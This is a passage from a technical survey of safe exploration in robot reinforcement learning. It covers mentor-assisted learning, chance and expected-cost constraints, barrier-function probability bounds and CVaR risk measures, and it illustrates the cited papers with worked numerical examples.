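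*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that relies on the Lipschitz constant L instead of a norm bound. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate. The 2025 paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting method is safe with high probability. The two-warehouse argument also applies here, since any set of safe measurements is compatible with a sudden drop just beyond them. A method that estimates smoothness from data must therefore still assume that the unexplored area resembles the explored one.

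### Learners that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger result about *asymptotically optimal* learning agents. The expected future reward of such an agent approaches, over time, the highest value still possible from its current position, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Under one further assumption, the agent is destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

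The first step of the proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the cart has driven over a strip nine times and gained nothing. In some conceivable world, identical to the real one so far, the tenth crossing brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, so it can't stop after nine crossings, or after any other number. If each crossing has at least some fixed probability of destroying the cart, the cart is certain to break eventually, by the same argument used for survival under random disturbances.

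The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It further assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable world in advance, but a robot can rule some out if its engineers give it a model of its own motion with bounded disturbances. And the theorem describes an infinite future, so it doesn't estimate when the agent will be destroyed.

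An agent is "incapacitated" if opportunities for its destruction eventually stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. But the theorem holds for any event, including hitting a person, which engineers often want to make impossible. For example, a welding arm behind a fence can still do its job even though it can't hit anyone.

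The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up on optimality. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an untested one might give 1 or nothing. An agent that weighs the possibilities by their probability tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% confident that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a better reward, but it also stops taking risks to find one.

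### Asking for help

A robot can also learn about a danger by asking someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, so its safety while exploring depends on the mentor. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calculates how much help such a learner needs. At each step, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent can also learn from similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in a situation a distance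 d away, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

Even so, they prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, so in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

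For example, suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1 and that the agent has to choose between two actions a million times. The range has 10,000 equal sections, and the right action in each section is independent of the right actions in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action is fatal with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

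The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern it could learn. Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold". The agent can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and situations are not concentrated too heavily in small regions, or if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite.

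Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. The agent asks for help at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose in a similar situation. As T grows, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

The limits on regret and on questions per step fall very slowly when a situation has many dimensions. With n dimensions and T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the limit on the total number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps in one dimension, the limits are 1% regret and 100,000 questions. For a simple drone with 12 state variables, they are 58% and about 760,000 questions. An actual agent may do better, but these limits guarantee little for such a drone.

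A robot also needs the mentor's answer in time, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m while a person thinks for two seconds. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use such an agent at all. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later extended the positive result to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects and the agent is never reset.

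### Violations in recent experiments

Recent methods supply the missing knowledge as a safe starting policy, a smoothness assumption, or both. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts with at least one policy known to be safe. The robot learns a model of its own motion and keeps track of every model that fits the data. It runs only policies whose expected penalty for unsafe behavior stays within a set limit under all of these models. From those policies, it chooses the one that leads to the states where its predictions are most uncertain. The data it collects there reduces the uncertainty, so more policies meet the safety limit.

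The proof shows that, with a stated probability, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every learning episode. Since the limit applies to an average, it doesn't rule out a collision in any one episode. In simulations of a pendulum and of a cart balancing a pole, the robot incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of learning, while a version that used only the best model did.

Yarden As and colleagues used neural networks for robots that learned from camera images. They considered it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network, so they allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. After the warm-up, the robots broke the limit far less often than with other methods. In three simulated tasks with rare rewards, they broke it only once.

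Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the robot a cautious policy to fall back on, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot follows its new policy as long as

cost so far + estimated worst-case cost of finishing with the cautious policy < budget.

(The full version gives less weight to later costs.) With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 3 and an estimate of 5, the robot may continue. If its next action would raise the estimate to 8, the total would exceed the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. The guarantee again limits the expected cost in every episode with a stated probability, and it assumes the cautious policy is safe in the real world.

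In five simulated tasks, the method kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning, even though the robots trained in a simulator that differed from their test environment. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. People could reset the car between attempts, and the researchers leave learning without resets to future work.

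*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers robots whose movements have random results. The robot knows the probabilities of these results but not which states are dangerous. Before each move, it checks that the places where it might end up are safe, whereas the comparison method checked only the target.

| Simulated test | Trials per method | Violations, target only | Violations, range of outcomes |
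|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 65% | 0% |
| Ground robot moving continuously | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% |
| Arm pushing unfamiliar objects | 55 | 50.9% | 0% or 3.6% |

The grid test was deliberately hard, since the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations in the continuous test mainly to poor settings, including smoothness assumptions, in the statistical model that predicts danger. They had also dropped the requirement that the robot always be able to return.

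In the third test, the arm had to cross a table without tipping any object by more than 18°. The objects looked alike but had different weights and balance. With a higher assumed level of randomness, the arm had no violations in 55 trials and reached its goal in 76% of them. With a slightly lower level, it had two violations and reached its goal in 82%. A real arm also pushed between partly filled crisp cans without tipping them too far, but in only two arrangements.

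### Moving the risk into a simulator

A robot can crash a million times in a simulator without hurting anyone, so simulation can replace many dangerous trials. But the robot learns only about the dangers that the simulator contains. For example, if every dark strip on a simulated warehouse floor is paint, a robotic cart learns that dark strips are harmless. It can learn to avoid them or look more closely only if an engineer thought to make some of them gaps in the floor.

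Wendl and colleagues assume in their theory that the simulator's error in predicting the robot's next state never exceeds a known maximum. Suppose a simulator predicts that the cart stops within 25 cm, and the engineers allow for an error of 5 cm. A policy that starts braking 30 cm from the wall is then safe. If oil on the floor lengthens the stopping distance to 40 cm, the cart hits the wall, however well it did in simulation.

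Someone has to run the real robot to find out how large the error is. Engineers can do this in an empty hall with padded walls, so that a mistake damages the robot rather than hurting a person. The warm-up in *ActSafe* represents this kind of controlled setting. Using recorded data doesn't avoid the risk either, because someone already took it when they ran the robot to collect the data.

Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general robots will inevitably meet situations that their training did not cover. Suppose the engineers believe there is a 1% chance that the real warehouse differs from everything they simulated, and that the cart would crash in half of the warehouses that differ. The risk of a crash from such a difference is then 0.5%, and the engineers can't rely on more training in the same simulator to reduce it.

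## What does it mean to be safe with a given probability or on average?

Engineers who cannot rule out failure usually limit either the probability that the robot fails at all or the average harm it does. A policy can meet one limit and break the other.

### Two kinds of limit

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure over a whole trajectory. For a horizon of T steps, it requires

Pr(x₀, x₁, …, x_T are all in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ,

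where δ is the accepted probability of failure. If δ is 1% and the horizon is an hour, the robot may leave its safe set in one hour out of 100 on average.

For an *expected-cost constraint*, engineers assign a cost c(x, u) to each combination of state and action, such as 1 for every step in which the robot touches someone and 0 for every other step. They then require

E[ Σ βᵗ c(x_t, u_t) ] ≤ d,

where the sum runs over all steps t, β is the discount factor (1 if there is no discounting) and d is the budget. A Markov decision process with such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward within the budget.

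Suppose a robot touches someone in 1% of its runs under one policy, for ten steps each time, and in 10% of its runs under another, for one step each time. Without discounting, both policies have an expected cost of 0.1 per run, so a budget of 0.1 allows both. A chance constraint with δ = 5% allows only the first. Which policy is safer depends on the robot. The first is better if the robot carries a blade, because any touch can injure. The second may be better if the robot is an arm that could pin someone against a wall, because a long contact may be far worse than a short one.

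A small enough budget does guarantee a chance constraint. Every run with a contact costs at least 1, so the average cost cannot be lower than the share of runs with a contact:

Pr(total cost ≥ 1) ≤ E[total cost].

This is a case of Markov's inequality, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability of contact at or below 1%. The reverse does not hold, because a robot that makes contact in only 1% of its 1,000-step runs could stay in contact throughout those runs, at an expected cost of 10. A budget of 0.01 can also be too strict, since it rules out the first policy above, which costs 0.1 but makes contact in only 1% of its runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this link to replace a chance constraint with a cost that standard learning algorithms can handle, but stress that the two are not equivalent.

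### Risk per step and discounted risk

A limit on the risk of each step can look much stricter than it is. If the risk is 0.1% per step, the total risk over 1,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The cart completes that many steps in 100 seconds.

The probabilistic barrier functions that Mestres and colleagues proposed in 2025 start from a limit per step. If the robot meets the barrier condition with a probability of at least 1 − p from every safe state, it stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (1 − p)^H. To keep the total risk below δ, engineers therefore need

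p ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H).

For a total risk of 1%, this allows about 0.001% per step over 1,000 steps and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step over an hour.

Guaranteeing such small probabilities takes detailed knowledge of the noise. One of their conditions uses only the mean and variance of the barrier function's next value. If the cart's noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the cart must aim for a distance of at least

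2 √((1 − p)/p) cm.

For p = 0.1%, this distance is 63 cm. If the engineers knew that the noise was Gaussian, 6.2 cm would be enough. For a 1% risk over an hour, the distance is 38 m, or 10 cm with that knowledge.

Discounting also hides risk, by giving later collisions less weight. Learning algorithms often discount future costs because a steady risk of collision would otherwise add up to an infinite expected cost over an infinite horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for only about 13% of one at the start, although it does the same harm. A robot that is certain to hit someone once, at step 230, has an expected discounted cost of 0.099 and stays within a budget of 0.1. A robot with a 0.1% risk of collision at every step has an expected discounted cost of 0.1, so it also meets the budget, even though it has a 63% chance of hitting someone within 1,000 steps.

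### Training within a budget

Many learning algorithms turn the budget into a price. They train the robot to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adds η × (measured cost − d) to λ, where η is a small positive number, but never lets λ fall below zero. The price therefore rises while the robot overspends and falls while it underspends.

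Suppose the budget is 0.1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at zero. The cart can either take care, which has a cost of zero, or hurry, which has a cost of 2.1 per run and earns 5 units of extra reward per unit of cost. The cart hurries until λ exceeds 5. Each round of hurrying raises λ by 1, so the cart exceeds its budget in each of the first six rounds. With λ at 6, it starts to take care, and λ falls by 0.05 per round. After 20 careful rounds, λ is back at 5 and the cart hurries for one round. The average cost over these 21 rounds is exactly 0.1, but the cost in the round of hurrying is 21 times the budget.

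A real policy changes more gradually, so its swings are usually smaller. But the penalty still rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, and Mestres and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally do not guarantee the limit during learning. If the robot learns among people, they would bear the risk when it exceeds the limit.

An average also puts no limit on any single run. With a budget of ten light touches per run, the robot may make 20 in half of its runs and none in the others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Saute RL*, require every run to stay within the budget with probability 1. They add the remaining budget z to the robot's state. Without discounting, it starts at d and follows

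z(t+1) = z(t) − c(x_t, u_t).

If z falls below zero, the robot receives a large penalty instead of its usual reward. Because the policy takes z as an input, the robot can learn to squeeze past people when it has eight touches left and take a detour when it has one.

With a finite penalty, the robot may still risk exceeding the limit of ten touches if the chance is small and the reward is high enough. Unbounded noise is a harder problem. If the robot has some chance of touching someone at every step, it could do so 11 times in a row, so no policy can guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

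### Bounding the risk with a barrier function

A barrier function can limit the probability of failure before the robot has made a single run. The version for random disturbances requires the barrier condition to hold on average, not for the worst disturbance:

average of h(next state) ≥ α h(present state),

where α is between 0 and 1 and is the share of the margin that must remain after a step. Clark's refuted theorem claimed that a condition of this type, in continuous time, made failure impossible. What the condition does give is a limit on the probability of failure over a finite number of steps. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general form of this result, which goes back to earlier work by Kushner. The simplest form appears in a paper by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024),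 *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. If h never exceeds B, then

Pr(the robot leaves the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K h(x₀)/B.

The proof begins by defining a measure of danger,

W_k = B/α^K − h(x_k)/α^k,

which rises as h falls. W is never negative during the K steps, because h is at most B and 1/α^k is at most 1/α^K.

W does not rise on average. At each step, the average of h may shrink by a factor of α, but W divides h by α one more time, which cancels the shrinkage. Mathematicians call a sequence that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. A gambler's money in a casino is an example, since every bet loses money or breaks even on average.

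By *Ville's inequality*, a supermartingale W that starts at W₀ and never becomes negative has a probability of at most W₀/L of ever exceeding L. A gambler who starts with £10 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than £100.

If the robot leaves the safe set at step k, h(x_k) is negative, so W_k exceeds B/α^K. The probability of this is at most W₀ divided by B/α^K, which is the bound above.

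The cart in the 20 cm aisle steers back to the middle at every step, against noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If e is its distance from the middle in centimetres, one possible barrier function is h = 1 − (e/10)², which is 1 in the middle and 0 at the walls. After each step, e² averages 4, so h averages 0.96, and the condition holds with α = 0.96 and B = 1. If the cart starts in the middle, its probability of hitting a wall within ten steps is therefore at most 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. If the noise is Gaussian, the true probability is about 0.0006%.

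The bound is loose because it has to cover every kind of noise with the same average effect on h. Suppose the disturbance is zero in 96% of steps and otherwise just over 10 cm in a random direction. Its standard deviation is also about 2 cm, but the cart hits a wall in 4% of steps, and its actual risk over ten steps is 34%. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties*, likewise explain that martingale methods produce loose bounds because they do not use the complete distribution.

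Engineers can bring in more knowledge about the noise by choosing a different h for the same safe set. The function h = 1 − (e/10)²⁴ is also zero at the walls, but it stays close to 1 until the cart is near them. Under Gaussian noise, its average after a step is about 0.999995. The bound then comes within a factor of ten of the true risk:

| Time | Bound with (e/10)² | Bound with (e/10)²⁴ | True risk with Gaussian noise |
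|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 34% | 0.005% | 0.0006% |
| 10 seconds | 98% | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 17% | 2% |

The improvement depends on the noise being Gaussian. Finding a good h is also much harder for a robot with many state variables than in this example, and Cosner and colleagues leave it to future work.

In 2023, Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with 500 simulated runs of a point mass that had to stay inside a square while its controller pushed it towards one wall. They describe the bound as quite conservative. In the same runs, the mass left the square more often, and went further outside it, with a filter that ignored the noise than with one that allowed for it. Ignoring noise can make a filter overestimate h. For the cart, a filter that uses only the predicted position, the middle of the aisle, calculates h = 1 and leaves out the 0.04 that noise subtracts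 on average.

The result also needs an upper limit on h, which a distance from a wall does not have. The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues removes this requirement by using Freedman's inequality, which works with the variance of h and the largest amount by which h can fall below its predicted value in one step. Suppose the cart's motor is off and the cart starts 1 m from a wall. Disturbances average zero, have a standard deviation of 2 cm and never exceed 5 cm. In the worst case, the cart reaches the wall after 20 steps, so a strict guarantee ends there. Freedman's inequality limits the probability of hitting the wall within 100 steps to

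(16/36)³⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 0.01%.

Here 20 is the starting distance divided by the largest disturbance, 16 is the total variance over 100 steps divided by the square of the largest disturbance, and 36 is their sum. In simulations, the bound was still higher than the observed failure rates, but much less conservative than assuming the worst case.

For continuous motion, engineers can compute the exact probability of staying safe instead of bounding it. Chern and colleagues show that this probability solves a convection-diffusion equation, the kind that describes how heat spreads through a moving fluid. If the cart sits in the middle of the aisle with its motor off, the equation gives a 23% probability of touching a wall within a second, while a martingale bound with the quadratic h gives at most 40%. But solving the equation requires the full distribution of the noise and, like Hamilton–Jacobi reachability,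 becomes impractical with many state variables.

### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The method that Mestres and colleagues published in 2026 aims to keep a robot's policy within its limit throughout training. The limit can be a chance constraint or an expected-cost constraint. The method works like a safety filter for the learning process. At each step, the learning algorithm proposes an update to the policy's neural network to increase reward. If that update would use up too much of the margin between the policy's estimated cost and its limit, the method replaces it with the nearest update that would not.

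If the first policy meets its limit on the probability of failure or expected cost, then with a probability of at least 1 − Kq, all policies over K updates stay within that limit plus an error term. Here q is the accepted probability that the estimates behind one update are too inaccurate. The error term depends on the number of simulated episodes per update and on any systematic bias in the estimates. The guarantee weakens with every update: with q = 0.01%, it holds with a probability of at least 90% after 1,000 updates and 40% after 6,000, and this lower bound reaches zero after 10,000. Engineers can choose a smaller q, but each update then requires more episodes. Even when the guarantee holds, the robot may still fail, because the guarantee limits only the probability of failure or the expected cost.

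Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. Its hips had to stay at least 67 cm above the floor while it walked and at least 40 cm while it squatted, and its hips and head had to stay below 20 cm while it crawled. Walking also had limits on tilt and balance. They also trained a Crazyflie, a very small drone, to fly to changing targets while keeping 10 cm away from obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

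In practice, training with the chance constraint itself tended to stall. They suggest its signal may be too sparse, since an episode either contains a failure or does not. They therefore used a discounted expected cost instead, chosen so that without discounting it would limit the probability of failure per episode to 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

In simulation, the method broke the limits far less often than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and earned similar rewards. For squatting, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with nearly the same performance. Ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which differed between tasks. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These hardware demonstrations don't include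 failure rates, so they cannot confirm a limit of 5% or 10%.

The theorem does not explain the low violation rates either. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on step size. They have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates. The theory also assumes a fixed constraint, but they tightened the height limit for crawling from 30 to 20 cm during training.

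Discounting removes what would otherwise remain of the guarantee. According to the paper's formula, it multiplies the limit on the probability of failure by the average of 1/βᵗ over the episode, where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99, this average is about 30 for a humanoid episode of 500 steps, which turns the 10% limit into 300%, and about 2,300 for the drone's 1,000 steps.

The method also guarantees that an unsafe initial policy will become safer, but this guarantee is weak with the humanoid's settings. Over the roughly 6,000 updates for squatting, the theorem guarantees that the initial violation shrinks by only about 6%. The robots became much safer than that in simulation, so the method may work well for reasons the theory does not yet explain.

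### The case for each limit

A chance constraint suits failures that end the run, such as a drone crash. It covers the whole trajectory, and people can understand a statement like "at most one crash in 1,000 flights" without knowing how the engineers defined a cost. But it counts a light brush and a crushed hand as the same failure. It also doesn't penalize further damage once the robot has failed, because a second collision in the same run doesn't change the probability that the run contains at least one.

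An expected-cost constraint accounts for duration, repetition and severity if the engineers choose the costs well. Because it adds up costs step by step, it fits how reinforcement learning already handles rewards, and the robot gets a useful signal even from a run that goes slightly wrong. It suits harms that accumulate, such as noise or wear on a warehouse floor. For serious injuries, an average can hide the worst runs, a problem CVaR addresses. Schoellig and colleagues classify constrained Markov decision processes as a relaxed form of safety, which gives up strict invariance in exchange for guarantees about long-term averages or probabilities.

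An almost-sure budget limits the touches in each run, which matters if the same person works beside the robot all day and would receive all of that day's touches. It is the hardest of the three budgets to meet, and some robots with unbounded noise cannot meet it.

All three can permit avoidable harm. A constrained Markov decision process gives the robot no reward for doing less harm than its budget allows. If hurrying raises the cart's reward by even 1%, the highest-reward policy within a budget of 0.1 may use all of it, although a much safer policy would do the job almost as well. A chance constraint has the same flaw, since a robot with a 1% limit gains nothing by reducing its risk to 0.1%.

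Defenders of budgets can reply that a limit of zero would leave many robots with no permitted policy. This justifies allowing harm that a robot cannot avoid, but not harm it causes to earn slightly more reward. *Soft constraints*, which Schoellig and colleagues also describe, distinguish between these two kinds of harm. They let the robot break a limit but penalise every violation. In convex problems, a well-behaved class of optimisation problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the planned motion breaks the limit only if no plan could keep it.

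Before they set a limit on risk, engineers can also estimate the lowest risk any policy could achieve. In the 20 cm aisle with Gaussian noise, even the safest policy has a 2% chance of hitting a wall each hour. A limit of 5% would allow more than twice that unavoidable risk. No policy could meet a limit of 1%, so the engineers would have to widen the aisle or reduce the noise.

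## How should rare but severe harm be counted?

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes through a hospital, and its engineers score the harm it might cause on a numerical scale. On route A, the robot causes a harm of 10 in 5% of its runs. On route B, it causes a harm of 1 in 4% of its runs and a harm of 46 in another 1%. All other runs are harmless.

Both routes have a 5% chance of harm and an average harm of 0.5 per run, so they are equivalent under either a chance constraint on harm or an expected-cost constraint. Yet the worst accident on route B is more than four times as bad as the worst on route A. To account for this, engineers need another *risk measure*, a rule that turns all the possible losses and their probabilities into a single number.

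### Value at risk and CVaR

The *value at risk* (VaR) for a share α is the smallest level of harm that the robot exceeds in at most that share of its runs. For α = 1%, it is 10 on route A but only 1 on route B, because harm exceeds 1 in just 1% of runs there. A robot that minimised VaR would therefore take route B, even if the worst harm there were 4,600 instead of 46, because VaR does not depend on the size of the harms above it.

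*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share α of runs. For a loss Z, the formula is

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α }.

Here t is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess over t, divided by α. A small increase in t raises the first term and lowers the second. The second term falls by more than the first rises as long as the harm exceeds t in more than a share α of the robot's runs, so the sum is smallest when t equals the VaR. On route B with α = 1%, t = 1 gives 1 + (0.01 × 45)/0.01 = 46.

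| Worst share of runs (α) | CVaR on route A | CVaR on route B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 23.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 46 |

The choice of α can decide which route counts as safer. Suppose padding reduces the worst harm on route B from 46 to 40. Over the worst 5% of runs, B now scores 8.8 and A scores 10, so B counts as safer. Over the worst 1%, B scores 40 and A still scores 10, so A does. More data would not settle the choice of α, because it is a value judgement about how much a rare, severe injury should count compared with more frequent, milder ones. Engineers may agree on every probability and every harm and still disagree about it.

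### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which properties any sensible risk measure for robots should have. They imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The risk measure ρ sets the size of the deposit. They assume that all costs are in money, and propose six axioms:

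| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain is not riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost of £100 adds £100 to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | If every cost doubles, so does the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits |
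| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always do badly at the same time get no discount |
| Law invariance | ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | It does not matter which disturbance causes which cost |

A risk measure that satisfies the first four axioms is *coherent*. CVaR satisfies all six, as do the average and the worst case.

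Some popular risk measures violate monotonicity, the requirement that a controller that never costs more than another should not be rated riskier. For example, many roboticists add the variance of the cost to its average to penalise unpredictability. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first never costs more than the second, but it scores 3.75 and the second about 3.44, so a robot minimising this score would choose the second.

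VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose a robot's arm and its wheels each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 1. At the 95% level (α = 5%), each has a VaR of 0, because its chance of causing a loss is below 5%. Together, their chance of causing a loss is 7.8%, so their joint VaR is 1. Engineers could therefore make the robot look free of risk by assessing its parts separately. With 25 such hazards, each would still have a VaR of 0, although the robot would have a 64% chance of causing a loss. In the example with two hazards, the CVaR is 0.8 for each and about 1.03 for both together, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

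Every measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs for different values of α. Engineers can therefore combine several values of α instead of choosing one, and the value judgement is then their choice of weights. If they give half the weight to the average over all runs and half to the average over the worst 1%, the original route A scores 5.25 and route B scores 23.25.

Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. For example, a humanoid's cost function might combine how far its torso leans with how far its gaze strays from a target. The robot can't do these two things separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean.

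### Protection against a wrong model

CVaR also protects against some errors in the robot's model. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) imagine an opponent who changes the transition probabilities to make the expected cost as high as possible. The changes may not make any trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as before. They prove that the highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the CVaR for the worst share α of outcomes.

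For α = 1%, the opponent can make an accident up to 100 times as likely. On route B, this raises the probability of the worst harm from 1% to 100%, so the expected harm becomes 46. On route A, a factor of 20 is enough to make the harm certain, so the expected harm cannot exceed 10. For α = 5%, the largest factor is 20. On route B, the probability of the lesser harm then rises to 80% and that of the worst harm to 20%, so the expected harm is 10, the same as on route A.

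The budget covers the whole trajectory. With a budget of 100, the opponent can double the chance of a slip at six steps, which makes a run with all six slips 64 times as likely. Doubling it at a seventh step would raise that factor to 128, which exceeds the budget. The result is therefore less pessimistic than a guarantee against the worst case at every step.

However, Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that these changes affect only events with a nonzero probability. If the model assigns zero probability to a collision with a forklift, multiplying that probability by any factor still gives zero, and CVaR offers no protection against the collision.

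### Plans that stop looking best

A plan that minimises CVaR at the start of a run may no longer look best later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the delivery robot minimises its average harm over the worst 10% of runs. In 90% of runs, the corridor is empty and the robot does no harm. In the other 10%, the corridor is crowded. The robot can then either take a detour through a ward, which always disturbs the patients and counts as a harm of 3, or squeeze through the crowd, which has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 20.

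At the start, the worst 10% of runs are those with a crowded corridor. In these runs, squeezing through causes an average harm of 2 and the detour causes 3, so the robot plans to squeeze through. If it recalculates when it reaches a crowd, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes are those in which squeezing through hurts someone. Squeezing through now scores 20 and the detour still scores 3, so the robot takes the detour. By its original measure, its risk is then 3 instead of 2.

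*Beyond CVaR* (2025) calls an optimal policy *time-consistent* if the rest of it is still optimal at every later step. Risk limits can be inconsistent over time in a similar way. In an example by Majumdar and Pavone, a policy exceeds its CVaR limit at the start but meets it in every state the robot could reach one step later.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the run. The robot in the hospital would then plan the detour from the start and keep to it. But squeezing through would score 20 at the start, even though it hurts someone in only 1% of runs, because this method takes the worst 10% of the worst 10%. After six such steps, the score could depend on one run in a million. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that these scores are harder to interpret.

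Choosing a different α does not solve this. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that only two law-invariant coherent risk measures, the average and the worst case, give the same result whether applied step by step or to the whole run.

The robot can instead keep to its original plan by remembering how much harm it has already done and which threshold t it started with. In the example, it would squeeze through the crowd. The people in the corridor might object, since they face a 10% chance of serious harm and gain nothing from the corridor usually being empty.

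Chow and colleagues proposed a planning algorithm that tracks the current risk level instead, and many later papers relied on it. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. In effect, it lets the robot choose its actions after the imaginary opponent has committed to its changes, so the algorithm can underestimate the risk. It still calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy correctly. Godbout and Durand later proved that in some problems, no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level.

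### Tests with robots

Engineers can build CVaR into a barrier function by applying the barrier condition to the average over the worst share of disturbances instead of over all of them, as Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) do in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*. For the cart in the 20 cm aisle with Gaussian noise, the barrier function 1 − (e/10)² averages 0.96 after a step, but about 0.78 over the worst 5% of steps.

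*DiffCVaR* (2026) combines such a barrier with a learned policy that adjusts its risk level and safety distance as a crowd changes. With 30 moving obstacles, more than in training, the robot succeeded about twice as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the barrier, it collided in 19.6% of runs.

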